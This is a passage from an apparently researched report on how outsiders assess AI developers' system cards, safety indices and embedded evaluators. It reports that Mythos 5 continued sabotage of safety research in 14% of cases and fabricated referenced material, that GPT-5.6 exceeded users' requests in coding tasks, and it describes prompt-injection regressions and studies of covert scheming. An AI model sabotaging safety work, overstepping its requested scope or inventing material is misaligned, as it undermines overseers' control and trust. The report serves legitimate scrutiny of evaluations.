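Meta's position also depends on when it was graded. The transparency index's scores were final by October 2025, and Meta had lost 29 points since the previous edition. The Institute graded Meta after the company published a much fuller report on Muse Spark in 2026. Meta's 8 points in *Silent Updates* instead reflect restricted access to its hosted models during part of the study, which made some features impossible to check.

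The Institute averages several people's judgements, while *Silent Updates* used a single rater to score every company. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies again. A single rater probably applies the criteria more consistently across companies, but any misreading of a criterion can affect the whole ranking.

Companies that supply information to the graders often score higher, but not always. Wan and colleagues report that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, but Anthropic, which did not prepare one, outscored OpenAI, Google and Meta, which did. Anthropic might have scored higher still with a report. In the AI Safety Index, the top four companies in Risk Assessment all answered the survey, but so did Z.ai, which got an F. xAI did not answer and got a D-. A survey response can fill gaps in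 public documents, but Z.ai's evidently could not make up for its lack of published tests.

The STREAM audit found Google DeepMind well behind OpenAI and Anthropic in reporting biology tests in 2025, but all three had the same Risk Assessment grade in July 2026. Google's reporting may have improved, but the grade can't confirm this because reviewers could also give the company credit under Risk Assessment for outside testing and bug bounties.

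### Whether the grades reward paperwork

A company could raise most of these scores without running better tests. For example, it could gain a point from Stanford by listing the risks it had considered, and it could do better on one of the ten Information Sharing indicators by filling in the Institute's survey, because that indicator records whether companies answered. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would get an F.

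Index developers largely concede this. Wan and colleagues say the effort companies put in considerably affects their scores. The Future of Life Institute says it struggles to distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It also says it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Abraham and Bucknall ask readers to treat their scores as measures of what outsiders can observe, not of how companies govern themselves.

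Disclosure still depends partly on conduct, because an honest company can't describe the sample size of a test it never ran. Several of the Institute's indicators cover whether the company did the work, and its reviewers clearly considered more than length, since Anthropic received only a C+ for Risk Assessment despite its very long cards. Even a good test gives the public no grounds for confidence if the company keeps it secret. The objection is strongest against people who read a transparency score as a safety score, which Stanford's researchers never claimed it was.

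The Institute's Current Harms grades allow a rough check because they rely less on what companies write about themselves. They are based largely on safety benchmarks run by outsiders and the record of real incidents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead there too, but the order changes lower down. Z.ai and Alibaba rank below Meta on Risk Assessment (F against D+) but above it on Current Harms (C- against D-).

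Companies that disclose little about dangerous capabilities can therefore do better on other safety measures than a company that discloses much more. This comparison is limited, because a model that refuses harmful requests on a benchmark may still know enough to help someone make a weapon. The Institute also warns that Current Harms probably understates the damage that AI products do. An F in Risk Assessment suggests that evidence is missing and doesn't indicate that a model is unusually dangerous.

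## Close readings of individual cards

Some critics take one system card, or a few, and check whether a particular claim follows from the evidence given. A company can receive credit in an index for publishing a test even if the test doesn't support the company's conclusion.

### Three substitutes for a laboratory test

In September 2024 OpenAI rated its o1-preview model Medium risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its rules at the time, a High rating would have blocked release until safeguards brought the risk down. OpenAI argued that the model fell short of High because making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. The company was still developing a laboratory study to test this directly, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

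In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, Righetti (2024) argued that such a test supports OpenAI's claim only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it. Righetti, who later co-wrote STREAM, looked up the expert scores that OpenAI had left out.

| Test | o1-preview | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in procedures) | 74.5%; 81% for the final version | About 79%, with internet search |
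| Tacit knowledge | 69.1% | Not published |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA experiments) | 39.4% | 60%, with specialised software |

The model matched experts on the first test. Outsiders could not tell whether 69.1% on the second was good or bad. Only the third test showed a clear gap, and Righetti doubted its relevance because its puzzles are harder than some of the work a weapon would require and have little to do with laboratory technique.

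The third result also looked odd, because four of the five scores OpenAI reported on the test were exactly 39.4%. Righetti says the test has 41 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 41 gives 39.4%. Getting 13 out of 33 right does, so OpenAI may have used a smaller set, which would also make identical scores more likely.

Righetti's most important objection is that the model took all three tests alone, so its scores may not show how much it could help a person. In an earlier OpenAI test of long biology questions, novices scored 20 to 30% with the internet and 50 to 70% with help from GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o by itself scored about 0% on questions of this type. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between, but if it did not, these results show that a model can fail a test alone and still help a person a great deal.

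Righetti concluded that the published tests were not enough to determine whether o1-preview deserved a High rating. OpenAI's card for o3, published the following April, filled the two largest gaps by including expert scores for both ProtocolQA and tacit knowledge, though the critique may not have prompted the change.

OpenAI disclosed that most of the o1-preview scores were for a version still in training. The problem recurred in December 2024 with the card for the full o1 model, in which readers noticed that o1 often did worse than o1-preview. Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes a reply from Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, that some of the scores were not for the released version, which should be better, and that OpenAI could have communicated this more clearly.

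### A warning level of 125%

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviews the biology tests of eight companies. One of its examples is a trial in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant additional risk, but participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, so reaching that threshold would require a score of 125%, which is above the maximum of 100%.

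If the top score was 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold and no model could have reached the warning level. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic published neither its range nor the marking scheme. The company does not seem to have addressed this issue publicly.

Anthropic had added stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would help a novice. An unreachable threshold would be a serious flaw in an argument that the model was safe, but Anthropic was not arguing that. Ho and Berg largely agree with the decision to add safeguards. They think the eight companies' tests, taken together, leave the risk plausible but unproven.

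Ho and Berg also question whether some benchmarks resemble an attacker's problem. In ProtocolQA, the model has to spot a mistake that the test's makers inserted into a published procedure, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. Written tests also don't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory, and sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons consider the lack of these decisive. Ho and Berg say that answering those sceptics would probably require trials in real laboratories, but that even these might mislead, for instance by giving participants equipment that an attacker would struggle to get.

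### Simula on the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), from the Norwegian research institute Simula, is one of the broadest readings of a single card. Six researchers at Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety, led by Michael Riegler, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documentation and did not test the models. They conclude that Anthropic overstates how far others can verify its results and understates how much some safety measures have worsened.

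#### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Several of the card's strongest benchmark results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own evaluation methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

Limited access to the models is a further obstacle to outside testing of dangerous capabilities. Only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5's filters pass hacking and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. A member of the public who ran a hacking benchmark on Fable 5 would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

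Testers could miss the switch because Anthropic's coding tool recorded it in a separate log rather than in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI. Developers who used the model through its API got a refusal instead, and had to decide whether to count it as a failure or send the question to Opus 4.8.

By the time Simula published its findings, nobody outside Anthropic could test either model. Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with an emergency US export control order that barred foreign nationals from using them.

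Some of these obstacles deserve more criticism than others. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 because of what it could do, and that restriction prevents some outside checking. But Anthropic could publish more about its testing software and scoring at much less risk than widening access to the model.

#### Regressions

Simula identifies three regressions in the June card, meaning results that are worse than the previous model's, and says Anthropic reports them with little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. Simula calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presents the model as better than the evidence shows. The table compares each regression with Anthropic's executive summary and with details from the card that Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

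| Regression | Anthropic's executive summary | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Compromising safety research | No mention; alignment "slightly behind" Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 went on with it in 14% of cases, Mythos Preview in 2% |
| Prompt injection (hijacking a model through text it reads) | Broadly comparable to earlier models; best result yet on one outside benchmark | Slightly worse than Mythos Preview on coding and computer use; worse in browsers |
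| Conversations about self-harm | "Some regressions", which new instructions in the Claude app largely fixed | 96% in the app, against an earlier best of 85% |

Simula's complaint is strongest for the first result, from a test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The summary should have included the rise from 2% to 14%, which Simula describes as a sevenfold increase. But the test seems to measure whether the model continues sabotage already under way, which is a narrower failing than starting it. The ratio also depends on very few cases if the test was small. With 50 attempts per model, for example, the count would have risen from one case to seven.

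Mythos 5 did better on a related measure, refusing to help with AI safety research 3% of the time, compared with 13% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz finds this hard to reconcile with the previous result.

The complaint is weaker for the other two topics, self-harm and prompt injection. Anthropic discloses the self-harm regression in the summary, although developers who build on the model don't get the Claude app's instructions. The prompt injection results were mixed, and Simula's published summary leaves out the record score. Mowshowitz objects instead that Anthropic ran these tests only on Mythos 5, so readers don't learn how Fable 5 performs with its safeguards on.

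Another regression is missing from both summaries. When a request referred to material that was not there, Mythos 5 invented it 18% of the time, up from 6% for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review its alignment chapter and printed the review. According to the review, the chapter is accurate, but Anthropic had expected some of the regressions as side effects of other improvements and does not explain why it accepted them. An explanation would have answered much of Simula's criticism, since a regression that a company knowingly accepted means something different from one it did not expect.

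Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The pattern continued in July, when OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for in coding tasks. OpenAI listed this among the six most important findings, but under a sentence about hacking ability. It also described its jailbreak results, including regressions, as "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test.

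#### Contamination and a hidden safeguard

Contamination means that a model has seen test questions during training, which can inflate its score. Simula reports that Anthropic stopped disclosing certain details about contamination in the June card, yet still rates Anthropic above OpenAI and Google on contamination and on comparisons with competitors' models. These findings can both be true because the first compares Anthropic with its own past and the second with its rivals. Simula needed Anthropic's earlier cards to detect the decline, but without the rivals' cards, the June card would have looked like a plain failure of disclosure.

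Simula's last finding concerns a safeguard that made Fable 5 less useful for building rival frontier models. Users were not told when it was applied, though Anthropic described it in the original card. It could alter the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal workings, and Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A hidden safeguard like this could also spoil outside tests of AI research ability, because a tester who saw a poor result would have no way of knowing that the company had weakened the model on purpose.

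Users objected strongly to the hidden safeguard, and Anthropic reversed its decision within two days. It apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and promised that users would see whenever a request went to the older model. It explained that it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to learn how to avoid it, so a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Simula's published summary lists the hidden safeguard among its criticisms but doesn't mention the reversal.

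### Disputed ratings

Mowshowitz's reviews of the 2026 cards focus more on ratings. In the June card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that the model had probably reached the level of danger the threshold was meant to capture, whatever the technical definition.

The argument is based on an exercise that, according to Anthropic, gave the strongest sign of CB-2 ability of any single test. Three pairs of generalist biologists and three pairs of specialists worked with Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Two of the generalist pairs scored higher than all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 72.5 working days without AI.

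This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If all six teams were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. The result could mean that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, or that specialists never had much advantage on this task. The 72.5 days saved is also an estimate. In November, graders of a similar exercise with the stronger Mythos 5.2 estimated only 15 days. A better model should save more time, so the tasks or the graders must have differed, and readers can't use the number to track progress between cards.

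Anthropic's account is fairly close to Mowshowitz's. The company says in the card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it blocked a wide range of biology questions in Fable 5. Mowshowitz mostly approves of the safeguards but objects that the thresholds are so high that they no longer affect any decisions, which leaves the public relying on the company's judgement.

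The dispute over AI research is sharper. Recent Claude models have beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so Anthropic no longer bases its rating on those tasks. Mowshowitz calls the remaining basis for the rating "mostly a vibe check", and points out that Anthropic thought the model useful enough for AI research that it kept rivals from using it for that purpose. METR, an outside tester, concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. Mowshowitz accepts the finding but thinks the standard is very high, since a model could speed up research a great deal without meeting it.

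By November, METR had estimated in a report that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold, two years of progress in one, corresponds to a factor of 2. Mowshowitz read the report a few days before reviewing the Fable 5.2 card, in which Anthropic again concluded that its model had not crossed the threshold. He rejected that conclusion.

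If METR and Anthropic were measuring the same thing, 1.9 is just below the threshold and the range extends well above it, so "not crossed" is defensible as a best guess but not as a confident finding. But they may have been measuring different things, because faster research work does not necessarily produce proportionally faster progress. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its own estimate, with a range, in the same units as the threshold.

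### Corrections after publication

The most visible correction to the June card came on June 25, 16 days after release, when Anthropic changed the alignment risk label in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. Mowshowitz's review had already given the label as "very low", so a careful reader could have worked out the correct label by comparing the two passages.

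On the same day Anthropic corrected a mistake in its reporting of BenchCAD, one of its tests of visual ability. It had described a change to the grading, but the published scores came from runs made before the change. No outsider could have found this mistake. The correction entry refers to section 8.15.4, which seems to be wrong, since the contents list puts BenchCAD under 8.16.4. Two weeks earlier Anthropic had corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on a simulated business task, from "max" to "high", and relabelled three charts that named Mythos instead of Fable. None of the listed corrections to this card changed a score in biology, hacking or AI research.

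Other changelogs show similar slips. The day after releasing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the new model but that came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. It also updated the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report.

In the February card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic originally restated an earlier commitment as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. It then corrected this to "all future frontier models", the wording of the original promise. This small edit matters more than most of the corrected numbers because anyone who had relied on the first version would have thought the commitment broader than it was.

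Anthropic deserves credit for keeping changelogs like these, which let readers see what changed. But it seldom records who found an error or whether the error affected any conclusion, so it is hard to tell how many corrections came from critics.

### Strengths and biases of the method

Close reading can find faults that a checklist would miss. Anthropic's fivefold threshold would satisfy a checklist item on whether the developer stated a threshold, and all three of OpenAI's substitutes would have counted as evidence in a tally of published tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) raises another such problem. Anthropic evaluated Opus 4.8's alignment using models largely from the same family, so agreement among the evaluators may only reflect shared blind spots. A checklist would reveal this only if whoever wrote it had already thought of the problem. The article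 praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, and argues only that some verdicts are more confident than the methods allow.

The results of a close reading depend heavily on the reader. Simula and Mowshowitz formed different impressions of the same prompt injection results. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable* is hostile to the June card but still describes it as more internally consistent than the Mythos Preview card. None of these readers used a published scoring scheme or reported how often a second person agreed. Readers also have their own interests. Righetti, for example, disclosed that two of the three tests in the o1-preview critique had funding from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Righetti then worked.

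Readers can therefore rely more safely on a critic's individual arguments than on the overall verdict. They can check the arithmetic themselves by multiplying 25% by five. The claim that Anthropic reports its regressions too quietly is a matter of judgement, which readers can better assess after looking at the summary.

Critics also tend to choose famous cards to read. The June card received at least three detailed readings. In the Epoch AI review of eight companies, Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had tested for biological risk. They give those four a few lines, but they criticize in detail the scoring used by Anthropic, which they consider the most open of the eight. They could make that criticism only because Anthropic had published both the baseline and the threshold.

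Righetti described the same problem in 2024, writing that the analysis was possible only because OpenAI had published so much, while other companies made their claims much harder to check. The hidden safeguard is a starker case. Mowshowitz argues that every AI company limits some answers in ways users can't see, but Anthropic took the blame after publicly documenting the safeguard's method and reach.

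A count of published criticisms is therefore close to useless for ranking companies, and could even produce a backwards ranking. Developers may publish less if they conclude that detail only brings criticism, though there is no good evidence that this has happened. Simula reports that Anthropic cut back on contamination details but does not say why. Critics can reduce the risk by stating what competitors disclose on the same point, as Simula did for contamination, and by treating a missing test as a worse fault than a flawed test that the developer described in full.

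## What cards disclose about testing by outsiders

Leading developers often let outside organisations test a model before its release and report some of the results in the card. How far readers can rely on those results depends on how long the testers had, which version of the model they used, who paid them and who chose the published wording. Much of the public information on these conditions comes from the Future of Life Institute's company survey for its July 2026 index.

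### Time, access and payment

Four of the five companies that answered the survey had commissioned outside tests of their flagship models, and the fifth, Z.ai, said it had not. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, tested three of the four models. A dash in the table means the company left the question unanswered.

| Survey question | Anthropic (Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
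|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute; its cards for others | US and UK government institutes, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design |
| Highest level of access | – | Helpful-only model, no filters | Filters off in the tester's subject | Helpful-only model, no filters |
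| Longest continuous access | – | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | – |
| Financial ties | – | None with the two governments or METR | Pays its testers | – |
| Publication | Testers may publish after company review | OpenAI has the final say on its card | Google has the final say on its card | – |

These answers give the most generous terms any tester received. For example, OpenAI gave at least one tester a helpful-only model but does not say that SecureBio had one. Some testers may have had the model for a few days rather than two or three weeks. OpenAI, Google and Meta also capped how much testers could use the model, though the caps were higher than for ordinary customers. Short access and usage caps limit how many prompts and scaffolds a tester can try, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

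The survey is also vague about model versions. OpenAI says outside testers had early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the final launch candidates, but doesn't say which testers had which versions. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about o3 a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). SecureBio's results, for example, came only from earlier checkpoints.

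In its survey answer, Google said it had documented all later changes to its model, but it added a comment that the Gemini 3.1 Pro card does not mention them. Google calls the changes very minor, and they may well be, but readers of the card could not tell that any had been made.

Outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished after OpenAI's staff were already using the model widely, while those of Muse Spark finished before it was broadly used inside Meta. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for example if a misaligned model tries to corrupt its successor. A test just before release would come too late to prevent that. Testing before internal use matters less for checking whether the public could misuse the model to make a weapon.

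OpenAI leaves SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo off its list of testers with no financial ties. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. It also gives them free use of its models, which it does not regard as a financial incentive. Google says it checks its testers' independence beforehand. Payment alone is a weak reason to distrust a result, because testing costs money. But a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to be lenient, and readers can take that into account only if someone discloses the payment.

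If a card only names the organisations that tested a model, readers can't tell whether a missing tester was too busy or was turned away by the developer. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly, because it was short of capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute.

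### Control over the published account

Google publishes high-level summaries of outside tests in its cards. OpenAI publishes excerpts or its own summaries, and shows testers the summaries before release so they can check the facts. Its testers need approval to publish results from pre-release testing. After release, they can test the model again and publish without permission, but they may no longer have access to a version with fewer refusals.

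A card's summary of outside testing is sometimes brief because the evaluator, rather than the developer, wants it that way. OpenAI says some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, and gives government testing as an example. This could explain why the GPT-5.5 card contains no scores from the US government's biology tests.

SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It did this for GPT-5.5, so readers can check OpenAI's description of the findings against SecureBio's account. OpenAI revised that description the day after release.

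Outsiders can also review a developer's own tests and reasoning instead of running new tests. Reviewers can catch an overconfident conclusion even when every score is correct. The survey's questions on outside testing don't cover such reviews, but METR did one for Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. It read both the public and private versions of the section on automated AI research, which concerns the same threshold as Anthropic's system cards.

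In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below the threshold of a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

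The public sentence matches Anthropic's best estimate but omits the uncertainty, which mattered a lot because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which someone who read only Anthropic's public report would not have expected.

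### AEF-1 and audit cards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard on the conditions under which its members work. SecureBio, which helped write it, describes what it does to meet the standard in five areas.

| Area | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for a model close to the released one, and for versions without filters or safety training; says publicly if its access was insufficient |
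| Conflicts of interest | Takes payment for some work and discloses it; never accepts payment that depends on the results |
| Autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its report |
| Methods and results | Reports the tests, scaffolds, tools, settings, model versions and period of access |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers mark confidential business information, but not hide unfavourable findings; says whether redactions affect its conclusions |

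SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it has shared. A large gap would suggest that a developer had trained on the shared ones.

AEF-1 applies to evaluators, so it can't require a developer to grant access. SecureBio can ask for a model without safety training, but if the developer refuses, it can only decline the work or report the limitation. Even if SecureBio reports it, the developer can leave the limitation out when summarising the test in its card.

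Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose recording this information in a standard form, which could be a section of a system card. An audit card has six parts:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the results out of date
- how they did it
- their access to the model, and their time, computing power and funding
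- how the developer or funder chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how to report errors

In each part, the evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. The entry on outdated results would be useful for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed after testing. Staufer and colleagues give substantial fine-tuning as one example of what can make results outdated.

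One study scored 20 evaluation reports from October 2023 to February 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and 0.15 for how evaluators were chosen and paid. No report scored 2 in either of the last two categories.

The sample includes seven reports by the outside testers METR, Apollo and the UK institute, and all seven scored zero for disclosing how the testers were chosen and paid. Outside testers therefore share the blame for the gap with developers. The scores measure only disclosure, so a tester could have earned full marks by reporting and explaining an awkward arrangement. The reports are also old, and both SecureBio and METR have since made a practice of disclosing funding or redactions.

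### Evaluators inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was getting employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR staff publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

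METR's assessment inside Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, more than three times as long as the longest access that OpenAI and Google reported in the survey. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

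METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It could also report that the figure fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

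METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust. Outside assessments can be published with less redaction than this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

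Anthropic has a more awkward arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, which it named as an embedded evaluator in September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, and Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, previously helped Anthropic build some of its biology tests. These connections don't show that the evaluation will be poor, but a card that cites it should mention all three.

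OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
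| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

These first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, not biology or hacking ability, so readers won't be able to use them to judge whether the dangerous capability scores in OpenAI's next card are sound.

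OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

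Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit on publication. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. If it found a serious problem in one of them, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would learn of it from the unredacted report, but the public would not. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1 and report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

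In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable, and Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

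## Reasons for withholding details, and ways to check them

Developers deliberately leave some details out of system cards, and some of their reasons are good. They may worry about helping attackers, leaking test questions into training data or revealing commercial secrets, or they may run out of time before release. Any of these reasons can justify withholding some details about elicitation, but they are much weaker reasons for leaving out baselines, sample sizes or margins of error.

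### Information that could help an attacker

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, warns in its guidance *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) that a report on a biological test can reveal hazardous information or draw attention to a way of misusing AI. It therefore sorts the details of such tests into three tiers, and favours sharing them more widely only where it is highly confident that this is safe.

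| Tier | Audience | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific domain; outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models\*; in-depth methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; model enhancements\* |
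| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to reduce the risk | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk marks details that may belong in a different tier depending on the result. For example, developers should normally name the model they tested, but not if the test exposed a serious weakness that an attacker could exploit.

The Forum puts human baselines in the public tier because it thinks publishing them is unlikely to add to the danger. It also wants developers to publish their analysis methods and any concerns about statistical power, which is hard for readers to judge without the sample size.

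The Forum's guidance conflicts with STREAM on elicitation, which the Forum calls "model enhancements" and places in the second tier. STREAM recommends describing the prompts, tools and scaffold publicly, while the Forum suggests publishing only broad principles, such as the use of tools, or the number of hours spent. The Forum also places in-depth methods for private benchmarks in the second tier, whereas STREAM recommends that developers explain publicly who wrote the answer key and how the marking worked.

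The Frontier Model Forum's decision to leave elicitation details out of its first tier is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. In a footnote, it says that many experts wanted these details to be public, but that there wasn't enough consensus to put them in that tier. Practice has also changed since March 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all naming scaffolds and tools in public documents, so they evidently thought those details were safe to publish.

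Developers have more reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a dataset for removing refusals than a token limit or a number of attempts. An attacker could use the jailbreak or dataset on the released model, while the token limit or number of attempts would give them little beyond a rough idea of how much effort to spend.

The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because that claim depends on how hard the testers tried, and describing failed attempts usually helps an attacker little. Those details could still help someone with a later, stronger model, which is a reason to leave out the most specific techniques.

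Like the industry's own association, participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured tiered disclosure, sharing broad findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

### Leaks into training data

Reed and colleagues suggest that the risk of contamination may discourage developers from printing example questions.

The risk that models will learn the answers is a reason to withhold test questions and answers, including where they appear in prompts, but not the rest of a prompt. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, includes a sample grading prompt with blanks for the question, the model's response and the reference answer, and a developer could publish its own prompts in the same form. Publishing the number of questions, the experts' average score or a confidence interval wouldn't reveal any answers either.

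### Commercial secrecy

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, which assesses whether the model might act against people's interests, gives two reasons for removing text from the public version. One is that the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, and the other is that it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it.

The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) define confidential information broadly, including anything an unreleased model produces and the terms of the contract itself. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

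Developers again have the strongest case for withholding elicitation details, because a scaffold that improves a model's performance on a hacking test may also be valuable to paying customers. A rival seems to have less to gain from a baseline, since an expert score on a private test is of little use without the questions, and the sample size is even less useful.

One option is to share sensitive material with evaluators under controlled conditions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes different levels of sharing. A cautious company might give evaluators only the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) and a list of what it can do, while a more open one might add the design of the scaffold. The system prompt alone can show whether a model failed a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because of an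 instruction.

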